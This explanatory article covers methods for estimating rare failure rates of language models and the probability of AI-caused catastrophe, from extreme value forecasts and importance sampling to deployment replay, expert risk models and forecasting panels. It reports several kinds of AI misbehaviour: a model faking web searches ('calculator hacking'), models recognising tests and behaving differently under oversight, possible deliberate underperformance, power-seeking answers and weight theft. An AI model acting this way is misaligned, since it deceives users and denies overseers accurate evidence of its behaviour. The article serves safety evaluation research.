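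The work builds on Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). That paper estimated how often, across a set of artificial prompts, a model's top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) would be one particular unlikely token. Jones and colleagues extended the idea to broader behaviours in four steps.

1. Measure the elicitation probability of every query in a small evaluation set of, say, 1,000.
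2. Rank the queries. The value that one query in 1,000 exceeds is roughly the highest that 1,000 queries will produce, and the value that one in 100,000 exceeds is roughly the highest that 100,000 will produce.
3. Convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, shows that under fairly general conditions the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. For one of them, the Gumbel, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises.
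4. Fit that line to the ten highest scores, extend it to the number of queries expected after release, and convert the result back into a probability.

On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the highest probability by the same proportion. Say the highest elicitation probability is 10^−6 among 100 queries and 10^−4 among 1,000, so the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, the highest probability is 10^−2.7, or about 0.002, among 10,000 queries and 10^−1.8, or about 0.017, among 100,000. So if a model had at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any of 1,000 test queries, the 100,000 queries it receives after release would probably include one on which it fails about one time in 60.

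To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for help with each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They split the requests into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000, which stood in for real use. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the model's token probabilities without sampling.

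Across four Claude models, forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. For forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, the share was 86 percent. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts were far off. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal curve to all the data instead of a line to the extremes, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

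Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates here because they can lead a developer to release a model it should have withheld. The Gumbel method tended to overestimate the risk, but it still underestimated it 34 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected of an unbiased method. The log-normal method underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time.

Jones and colleagues also forecast aggregate risk for up to 500,000 queries. With 1,000 evaluation queries, their forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal method. They found that aggregate risk could be high even when no single query had a high elicitation probability.

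In another experiment, they varied the system prompt, the instructions an application gives a model, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer was power-seeking or self-preserving. The average error in estimating the highest probability of a bad answer was 0.05 overall, but 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the evaluation set had made the bad answer the more likely one.

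None of these forecasts extended more than three orders of magnitude beyond the evaluation set, because checking them required generating the larger set. A forecast for a billion queries from an evaluation set of 1,000 would extrapolate six orders of magnitude, without evidence that the line stays straight that far. The fit also depends on ten data points, so a different sample of queries can change its slope. And if the worst failures come from a kind of query missing from the evaluation set, such as one with a secret trigger phrase, the ten highest scores won't reflect them.

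### Making failures common enough to count

Jones and colleagues used a fixed sentence because measuring the chance of any harmful answer takes many samples. Importance sampling can reduce that number. The evaluator creates an altered version of the model that fails often and samples answers from it. The evaluator then weights each failure by the probability that the original model would give that answer, divided by the probability that the altered version would. The sum of the weights divided by the number of samples estimates the original model's failure rate.

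Suppose a model can give two harmful answers to a question, A with probability 0.00002 and B with probability 0.00008, so its failure rate is 0.0001. An altered version gives A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.2. Out of 500 answers from the altered version, about 50 will be A, with a weight of 0.00002/0.1 = 0.0002 each, and about 100 will be B, with a weight of 0.00008/0.2 = 0.0004 each. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's failure rate. If the evaluator had sampled the original model 500 times instead, they would have had a 95 percent chance of seeing no failures.

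The method can give very inaccurate estimates if the altered version rarely fails in one of the possible ways. Suppose it produces A half the time but B only once in 100,000. A typical run of 500 then contains about 250 As, each with a weight of 0.00004, and no Bs, so the estimate is 0.00002, a fifth of the true rate. About one run in 200 does contain a B, whose weight of 8 raises the estimate to 0.016, or 160 times the true rate. The estimates are correct on average, but an evaluator who repeats the run ten times will most likely get ten similar figures, all about a fifth of the true rate.

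Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They warn that an evaluator can't rule it out by inspecting the weights, because the sample doesn't contain the neglected failures.

Researchers have tried several ways of altering the model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) push it towards harmful answers by adding a vector to its internal activations as it runs. They tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully when it gave its single most likely answer, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them when randomly sampled 10,000 times per request. Importance sampling matched the rates from this brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could measure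 a rate of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples.

In the same experiments, Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the target, and the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rephrasing raised Phi-4's probability from about one in a million to 0.19. A precise estimate for one prompt therefore doesn't reliably predict how often a model will fail when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words. To account for this, Angell and colleagues estimated the rate for many wordings and used extreme value theory to predict the worst case among wordings they had held back.

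Yang and colleagues retrain the model's weights to make the failure more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the original. This let them measure events as rare as one in a billion on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. For GPT-2 Small and events between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method needed on average over 800 times less computation than direct sampling, including the retraining. In most cases, the event was a particular token appearing in a passage of 10 to 50 tokens. The researchers chose these events because they could calculate the true probability another way. The method saved less computation on more complicated events. When three words had to appear in any order, it needed at best about 11 times less computation than direct sampling, and for the more common combinations it needed more because of the retraining.

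A developer that has trained a failure out of a model also has the version from before that training. Reichherzer and colleagues use both versions to estimate how often the trained model still fails. At each token, they shift the probabilities to reverse the effect of the training, and they continue past the earlier version until failures are common. They measure the failure rate there and how steeply it changes with the shift, then extrapolate back to the trained model. In one test, Qwen3-8B had to write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. Two thousand runs typically produced no failures, and measuring the rates directly before and after training took a few hundred thousand runs. In 37 of 41 test cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct measurement. With about 1,000 labelled runs, the method could estimate rates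 down to around 1 in 100,000.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Splitting breaks the path to a rare failure into more likely steps, without changing the model. A one-in-a-million event has the same probability as six one-in-ten steps in a row. If an evaluator can define six stages of increasing severity, and can start each stage from cases that completed the one before, then 1,000 samples per stage will give about 100 cases that complete it. Testing the model directly with the same total of 6,000 samples would almost certainly produce no failures.

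*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses splitting to search for prompts that make a model's answers extremely long or repetitive. The method needs only the model's answers, so the study could include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose weights are not public. It produced estimates with as few as 200 evaluations. However, an algorithm builds the prompts from random numbers and another model's vocabulary. The resulting probabilities can be used to compare models on the same artificial prompts but, as Eshra and colleagues make clear, they do not estimate how often such answers occur in deployment.

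Liu and colleagues apply splitting within a single answer. At set points they pause the model, group the unfinished answers, and redistribute the samples so that groups likely to end in failure get more continuations. Each group keeps its share of the probability, which passes to its surviving copies. The estimate is correct on average however the evaluator forms the groups, but poor groups waste samples. In their main comparison, on a tiny story-writing model with a failure rate of about 1 in 80,000, splitting with the best grouping did as well as direct sampling with about twice as many samples. With random grouping, it did only as well as direct sampling with less than a fifth as many. Even with the best grouping, estimates from separate runs varied by more than the failure rate.

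Splitting guided by the model's internal states saves less, but its samples all come from the original model, so an evaluator can reuse them if the definition of failure changes. When Liu and colleagues widened their definition to include milder toxic stories, the errors of two methods that bias the model towards failure grew from under 8 percent to about 60 percent, because their samples had largely skipped those stories. Splitting had sampled them too, so its errors stayed near 2 percent.

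| Method | What the evaluator needs | Models tested | Saving or cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Weights and examples of harmful answers | Five small open models | 10 to 20 times fewer samples | The altered model neglects a way to fail |
| Yang and colleagues | Weights and a signal that tracks the failure | GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2 | Over 800 times less computation for very rare single-token events | The signal overlooks a way to fail |
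| Reichherzer and colleagues | Token probabilities from before and after training | Qwen3-8B among others | About 1,000 labelled runs for rates near 1 in 100,000 | The failure rate bends away from the extrapolated line |
| Liu and colleagues | A useful way to group unfinished answers | A tiny story model and two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters | About twofold at best in the main comparison | The groups don't separate risky answers from safe ones |
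| Eshra and colleagues | Only the model's answers | Ten open models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | As few as 200 evaluations | Real prompts differ from the artificial ones |

The largest savings come from the smallest models and the simplest failures. It is unclear whether they would carry over to a frontier model that works for hours with many tools, partly because nobody has a true rate to compare the estimates with. All five methods also need a way to decide which answers count as failures. Yang and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by looking for particular tokens, but another model usually judges harmful content. If that model wrongly flags one harmless answer in 100,000 and the true failure rate is one in a million, false alarms will outnumber real failures by about ten to one.

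### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has developed a method for estimating the rates of failures that are uncommon but not extremely rare. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour. The forecast rate for each kind is the share of replies that show it. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real traffic and compare the results with the forecasts.

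They analysed about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, held with four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to deceiving users about tool use. For comparison, they used OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of prompts that had caused trouble in the past and cover only disallowed content.

The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases (92 percent) where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The existing tests did so in 7 of the 13 (54 percent). With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing tests in 16. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median error in the predicted rates was a factor of 1.5.

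The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it were running a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. A developer that could tolerate ten cases per 100,000 would have wrongly concluded from that forecast that the rate was acceptable.

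Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the live one. They found this by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations and comparing the results with its real traffic. They estimate that without these differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging for later versions of the method, but a developer looking at 20 forecasts before a release cannot tell which one is off by a factor of 21.

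For GPT-5.4, simply predicting that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's did about as well as the simulation. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 misbehaviours but had no advantage in the overall score. Its advantage was clearer for misbehaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it did better on 8 out of 11. Developers most need to know about these misbehaviours, but can't identify them in advance.

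The researchers had publicly registered their forecasts and scoring rules. They report that they improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the results, and later corrected two mistakes that had both favoured the simulation. No version of the forecasts was significantly better than assuming no change.

The simulation can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a later replay showed that an automated audit would have found it before that release. For GPT-5.4, the detection limit for new behaviours was about 1 in 35,000 replies. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 would contain about 20 cases, and the researchers assumed their audit would detect anything that occurred at least ten times. OpenAI says it can measure rates down to about 1 in 200,000 messages.

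Catastrophic failures would have to be far rarer than that. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but would happen around 100 times in a billion real conversations. The researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, which is importance sampling applied to the choice of conversations.

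### Changed usage and recognised tests

All these methods estimate a failure rate for a particular mix of conversations, and that mix can change after release. Jones and colleagues drew their evaluation and deployment queries from the same source, so they did not test what happens when adversaries adapt to the model or customers use it in new ways. In OpenAI's simulation, using an older model's conversations to predict a newer model's behaviour caused fairly small errors, but those models succeeded one another within months and did similar work. Williams and colleagues caution against applying their results to sudden jumps in capability. For example, if only the new model can make payments, even a million conversations with the old model without a failure would not test how the new one handles money.

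Older data make the forecasts less accurate, though not useless. When Williams and colleagues replayed public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent private ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. This matters for outside auditors, who usually have no access to a developer's private traffic.

Failure rates are harder to estimate for agents because their behaviour depends on files, websites and other tools that change from day to day. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could also cause the harm that the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, using 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a model asked to pick the real session out of a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6 percent of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original session, the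 code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. If it recognises 99 percent of tests and never misbehaves in those, only 10,000 of a million clean tests provide evidence about its behaviour in ordinary use. The upper bound on its failure rate then rises from three in a million to three in 10,000, which raises the bound for a billion conversations from 3,000 failures to 300,000.

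The figure of 99 percent is realistic for conventional tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled between 98.9 and 100 percent of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. According to OpenAI, it labelled 5.1 percent of simulated conversations as tests. A model that can identify a test when asked won't necessarily do so unprompted or behave differently as a result. But in tests designed to reveal scheming or cheating, the model's written reasoning mentioned the oversight process in 62 to 76 percent of cases, compared with 0.12 percent in real use.

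Replaying real conversations removes most of the obvious clues that a model is being tested, such as exam-style questions. This doesn't work for situations that have never come up in real use. To test how a model would respond to a chance to steal its own weights, for example, an evaluator has to invent the scenario. Two of the three measures of test recognition also rely on the model's written reasoning, so they would miss a model that noticed a test but didn't mention it there.

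## From model misbehaviour to the probability of a catastrophe

Suppose a developer knows that its model gives usable advice on making a weapon in exactly one conversation out of 100,000. A billion conversations will then contain 10,000 such answers, most of which will go to students, novelists and people curious about what the model will say. If one answer in 100 million leads to a catastrophe, the probability of a catastrophe is about 0.0001, and the developer in the running example should release the model. If one in a million does, the probability is about 0.01, and the release has an expected loss of about $9 billion. The misbehaviour rate is the same and perfectly calibrated in both cases, so the developer can't use it to tell which case it faces.

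A model's harmful answer leads to a catastrophe only if someone wants to do harm, has the money, materials and skill for whatever the model can't do for them, and completes the remaining steps before the police, the target's security staff or the health system stop them. Where no human attacker is involved, the damage depends on the setting. An agent that deletes files does little damage on a laptop with a backup, but a great deal in a hospital without one. The misbehaviour rate can also understate the danger, because an attacker may need only answers that look harmless individually, which no grader would count as misbehaviour.

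*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a model's capabilities as a source of risk, not as the risk itself. The paper grew out of a workshop with 22 experts. Its authors include members of the research organisation SaferAI and of the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, which have each proposed a way to link capabilities to harm.

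### SaferAI's six steps

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) presents SaferAI's method for building a risk model, a set of equations that describes how harm comes about. SaferAI has so far tested the method mainly on cyberattacks.

1. **Scenarios.** The modellers combine types of attacker, target and method of attack. Their categories for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, which they cut to a handful by asking which ones have happened before, which are plausible, and where AI would help most.
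2. **Parameters.** They split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success at each necessary step, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. **Baseline.** They estimate every parameter for attackers who make little or no use of AI, using historical rates and incident reports, and have an expert review the figures. To check that a review would catch mistakes, they falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three.
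4. **Indicators.** For each parameter, they pick something measurable about an AI model that bears on it. In practice this is a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, which they rank by difficulty.
5. **Uplift from AI.** They ask experts how each parameter would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty. The experts give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. They then discuss their answers and revise them.
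6. **Aggregation.** A computer draws a value for every parameter from the range of expert opinion, works out the annual damage and repeats this many times, a technique known as Monte Carlo simulation. The spread of the results supports statements such as "a 10 percent chance of more than $1 billion in damage a year".

The fifth step relies on judgement to get from what a model can do to what people would do with it. This is slow, since experts may need a month of part-time work for a single risk model. SaferAI therefore tried replacing them with a language model playing five invented cybersecurity professionals. Its answers closely followed those of one of two human groups, and barely changed when the researchers swapped one benchmark for another that measured similar skills. Murray and colleagues concede that both methods could be wrong even when they agree.

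A developer would need to adapt the result in two ways before using it for a release decision. SaferAI's example question assumes a criminal group with full access to the AI model, so the developer would have to use a misbehaviour rate to account for how often the model's safeguards stop such a group. The developer would also have to estimate how much risk this particular release adds, because SaferAI measures uplift against a world without AI. If attackers could already cause a catastrophe with probability 0.0004 using other companies' models, and the new model would raise this to 0.0005, the release adds 0.0001.

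That second adjustment is controversial. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the Berkeley proposal, warns that companies that compare each model only with its predecessors can gradually come to accept a risk they would have rejected at the outset. The added risk is the right figure for one developer's choice, but anyone who can influence all the developers at once should use the total.

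### A short chain with shared uncertainty

Suppose a model will be on sale for a year and could contribute to a catastrophe only if one of five groups used it to carry out an attack. Each group would make one attempt, which requires four steps, each with a 0.1 probability of success. An attempt then succeeds with probability 0.1⁴ = 0.0001, and the probability that at least one of the five succeeds is about 0.0005. With the benefit and loss from the running example, the release has an expected value of about $500 million, so the developer should release the model.

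The 0.1 figure is an average, though. Suppose the experts think the true probability for each step is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18. If their errors on the four steps are independent, the combined probability estimate doesn't change, because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages.

But the errors probably have a common cause. Nobody knows before release how useful the model will be to an attacker, and if it turns out to be a good tutor for one step, it will probably be a good tutor for the others. In the extreme case, all four probabilities are 0.18 or all four are 0.02. The average chance that an attempt succeeds is then

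(0.18⁴ + 0.02⁴) / 2 ≈ 0.0005,

which is five times higher than before. The number of attempts may depend on the same thing. If nine groups would try when the steps are easy and only one when they are hard, the average is still five, but most attempts now take place in the world where they are likeliest to succeed.

| Assumption | Probability of catastrophe | Expected value of release |
|---|---|---|
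| The four steps vary separately | 0.0005 | $0.5 billion |
| The four steps are all easy or all hard | 0.0026 | −$1.6 billion |
| More groups also try when the steps are easy | 0.0047 | −$3.7 billion |

Every parameter has the same average in all three rows. A modeller who estimated each average correctly and then multiplied them together would have recommended a release with an expected loss of $3.7 billion.

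Murray and colleagues deal with part of this problem. They ask for the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have succeeded, which is enough in principle. In the second row, an expert who answered correctly would give 0.1 for the first step, 0.16 for the second, and 0.18 for the third and fourth, because success so far is evidence that the model is useful. Experts may find this adjustment hard to make when they are told only to assume that the attackers are already inside the network. Each run of the simulation also draws all its values from one expert, so an expert's pessimism about every step carries through the whole run. But Murray and colleagues say that they do not model the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, which is the difference between the second and third rows.

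Two other simplifications lower their estimates. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average damage, not how much damage varies between attacks, so the method probably understates the risk when a few attacks do most of the harm. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extreme cases separately. They also leave out a leak term, which is an allowance for routes to harm that nobody has listed. In the example, an unlisted route with a probability of 0.0005 would double the risk and bring the release to its break-even point.

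### Bayesian networks

The Berkeley proposal is to build the common causes into the risk model using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect uncertain quantities. Each quantity has a table of probabilities that depends on the quantities with arrows pointing to it. In the example, the modeller would add a quantity called "usefulness to attackers", with arrows to each of the four steps and to the number of attempts. The network then gives the figure in the third row without further adjustment.

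SaferAI also uses a Bayesian network for its final step, but mainly to link the stages of one attack. The Berkeley group wants to model the wider system, including defences, and estimate the probability that the risk is, for instance, "low", "high" or "intolerable". A developer could then ask which new capability would do most to make the risk intolerable, or which defence would do most to prevent that.

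A network also shows how much new evidence should change the estimate. Suppose the steps are all easy or all hard, with five attempts either way, and a trial finds that novices do much better at a relevant task with the model's help. If this result is four times as likely when the model is useful to attackers as when it isn't, the probability that the model is useful rises from 50 to 80 percent, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 0.0026 to 0.0042. An equally strong result in the other direction would lower the probability of catastrophe to just over 0.001. The developer should withhold the model after either result, so the trial isn't worth running for this decision.

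Jackson and colleagues at Berkeley prefer networks to Monte Carlo simulation partly because simulations typically need historical data. But SaferAI runs its simulations on expert opinion, and the Berkeley networks would often depend on it too, so the contrast is weaker than it sounds. Engineers have used such networks for ship collisions and for chain reactions in chemical plants, where accidents are also rare. However, Jackson and colleagues describe their inputs as plausible ranges, not calibrated frequencies, and a network can't produce calibrated estimates from uncalibrated inputs.

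Each extra yes-or-no quantity that points to another in the network doubles the number of rows in the second quantity's table, and someone has to supply the numbers. The arrows also can't form a loop, so a basic network can't show attackers and defenders responding to each other.

### What the modellers still dispute

Most of the disagreements in the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues are about how much detail the evidence can support. A risk model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten has 45. Most current risk models treat the parameters as independent, an assumption that Jackson and colleagues call rarely justified. But adding each relationship requires estimating another number, and the uncertainty about that number can outweigh the improvement in the model.

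The same trade-off applies to the steps of an attack. Murray and colleagues find that a narrow question is easier to answer than a broad one, such as whether a hostile state could break into a given system. But an expert who answers the broad question can allow for methods that nobody has written down. Experts who answer narrow questions may also each picture a different attack, in which case their combined answers describe none of those attacks. Many participants in the workshop doubted that more detail was worthwhile given how poor the data are now.

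Risk models also go out of date. The Berkeley paper describes how, in early 2025, a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations in a month. By November, Anthropic had found a state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. A risk model built around the first case would have needed a different attacker within the year. Workshop participants broadly agreed that modellers should revise their work when something important changes, not only on fixed dates, but many doubted that the field had the staff to keep up.

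There was more agreement that a risk model covering only some scenarios gives a lower bound on the total risk. Such a figure can help a company choose between two safeguards, because the estimates for both may be off by the same amount. It is much less useful for showing that a release is safe, which requires an upper bound. The workshop paper favours building several different risk models and comparing them, as climate scientists do. Modellers learn which assumption matters when the models give different results, but models that give similar results may still all omit the same thing.

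Without a record of catastrophes, no one can check the final probability. Researchers can check some of the estimates behind it, for example by predicting how much an AI model will help novices in a controlled trial and then running the trial. That would test only one or two of those estimates.

### Asking forecasters directly

Instead of building a chain, researchers can ask people directly for the probability at the end of it. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The ninth round ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death, within a five-year period, of more than 10 percent of the people alive at its start, and asks how likely AI is to directly cause one. The median expert gave a probability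 of 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050.

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which AI models estimate every week the probability of a global catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of the population and has AI as its proximate cause. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that the institute uses the four models with the highest scores on an index of general capability, with at most one from each family, and publishes the median of their answers. At the launch the four were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

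| Probability of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Median expert, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Median expert, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Median of four AI models, September 10, 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5 percent (Opus 5) to 7.5 percent (GPT-6 Astra). People can differ far more. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 forecasters and experts who already disagreed about AI and asked them how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group's answer was 20 percent, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12 percent. A panel's median does not show a gap that large, and a developer whose break-even probability falls inside the gap gets no clear answer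 from the panel.

The definition of the event matters even more. In the same 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62 percent probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, which is 31 times the figure for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters gave 70 percent and the public 35 percent. An "expert estimate of catastrophic AI risk" is therefore ambiguous unless the event is defined.

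Neither figure fits the running example. An event that killed 10 percent of the world's population would kill about 800 million people, and pricing it at $1 trillion would value each life at about $1,250. The break-even probability for such an event must therefore be far below 0.001. The forecasts also cover all developers' activity over several years, while a release decision concerns one model. There is no agreed way to divide 0.3 percent among the releases between now and 2030, and an equal division would make little sense. Only 0.01 percentage points of the dashboard's 0.47 percent fall in the first 12 months, so most of the risk in the AI models' forecasts evidently comes from systems that don't exist yet.

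A forecast that depends on what a model can do is closer to what a developer needs. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 working paper, reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters on the risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The difference of 1.2 percentage points is an estimate of the risk those abilities add. This estimate is for language models in general, and a developer whose competitors already sell a model with the same abilities would be responsible for only part of the increase.

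### Does ordinary forecasting skill carry over?

The case for trusting these numbers rests on the forecasters' records elsewhere. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that the best AI models now do about as well as superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024 and have stayed fixed while the AI models improved. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in superforecasters, but its objection is fair. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters still lead individual bots on another leaderboard.

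These forecasting contests are weak evidence of skill at estimating very small probabilities, whoever is ahead. A typical question concerns an election or a price, where past cases offer a starting point and the answer arrives within months. Forecasters can learn from the results that their 70 percent should have been 60. They get no such correction for a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030, and a forecaster who habitually said 0.1 percent when the truth was 0.01 percent would score almost as well on the benchmark. If a release had a break-even probability of 0.05 percent, that error would reverse the decision.

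Some of the skill should still carry over to rare events, because good forecasters look for comparable cases, break questions into parts and notice when a story has too many steps. That is a reason to prefer their estimate to an untrained person's, but it doesn't show that their estimate is within a factor of ten of the truth.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that each AI forecaster does its own web research. A forecaster may well find the published expert surveys this way, in which case its forecast partly copies theirs. All four forecasters come from either OpenAI or Anthropic, so they may also share mistakes. The workshop paper raises a related concern about language models that stand in for experts in a risk model. They belong to the class of systems being assessed, and more capable ones might slant their answers. The dashboard's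 6 percent and the experts' 2 percent are not independent estimates of the same risk, though this doesn't show that the 6 percent is worse.

### The chance that the risk model is wrong

Whether it comes from a chain, a network or a panel, a very small probability has a weakness that Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg described in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using safety estimates for the Large Hadron Collider as their test case. An expert who calculates a risk gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that the calculation is sound. The theory behind it may be false, the model may leave something out, or someone may have made an arithmetical mistake. The full probability therefore has two parts:

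P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed).

Suppose a risk model reports one in a million. It has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong the risk is one in a thousand. Then

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011.

The second term is ten in a million, ten times the reported risk. Refining the calculation until it gives a risk of one in a billion would barely change the total, because nearly all of the total comes from the possibility of error. To lower the total to two in a million, the modellers would have to reduce the chance of a flaw from 1 percent to 0.1 percent.

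When a risk estimate is small, errors in the two directions don't cancel out. If the estimate is one in a million, the true risk can be lower by at most one in a million, but it can be higher by almost any amount.

Murray and colleagues describe an error of this kind. Their calculations take test results at face value, but the testers may have failed to bring out everything an AI model can do, or the model may have deliberately underperformed. Either would lower every parameter in every scenario. They write that the probability of this would outweigh any other parameter if the risk model included it. A 1 percent chance of being wrong seems too low for a method that omits this probability and has no leak term and no record of predictions.

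The obvious objection is that the one in a thousand is itself a guess. The risk model was supposed to replace guesswork, and now its output depends almost entirely on a number that no calculation supports. Other guesses give very different answers:

| Risk if the risk model is wrong | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 in a million |
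| 1 in 10 | 1,001 in a million |

The 1 percent is also a guess, and any method of estimating it could be flawed. An analyst could choose figures large enough to stop a release or small enough to approve it, depending on which outcome they wanted.

The objection is right that the correction has no precise value, but leaving it out amounts to assuming either that the risk model can't be wrong or that its errors don't matter. Both assumptions are harder to defend than a rough guess. If the risk model turned out to be worthless, the developer would fall back on whatever it believed without it, such as a panel's forecast, so that belief is a sensible source for the guess. Direct forecasts are therefore useful even to someone who prefers to build chains, provided that the panel has considered the right event.

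The developer may not need a precise figure for the risk if the estimate is wrong. Suppose the break-even probability is 0.001, the reported risk is one in a million, and the estimate has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. The decision then changes only if the risk in the case of error is above about one in ten. A guess of one in a thousand raises the total risk to 11 in a million, which is 11 times the reported risk but still about 90 times below the break-even point. A guess of one in a hundred also keeps the total below that point, so the developer can release the model in either case.

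The earlier chain with four separate steps leaves much less room for error. It gave a probability of 0.0005, half the break-even probability. If there is a 20 percent chance that the chain is wrong, the release is no longer worthwhile if the risk in that case exceeds 0.003. Letting the four steps be easy or hard together raised the risk to 0.0026, and also letting the number of attempts vary with them raised it to 0.0047.

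## Checking and scoring very small probabilities

Rain forecasters can soon check whether it rains on 30 percent of the days to which they gave a 0.3 probability, but forecasters of AI catastrophes would have to wait much longer. Suppose they give every new frontier model a 0.1 percent probability of causing a catastrophe when the true risk is 1 percent. Only a catastrophe can reveal the mistake. As with clean test runs, n releases without a catastrophe put a 95 percent upper bound of about 3/n on the risk. To reject a risk of 1 percent, an observer would need about 300 releases without a catastrophe, which would take ten years at 30 releases a year. If the risk really is 1 percent, those ten years would bring an average of three catastrophes and, at the costs in the running example, an expected loss of $2.7 trillion.

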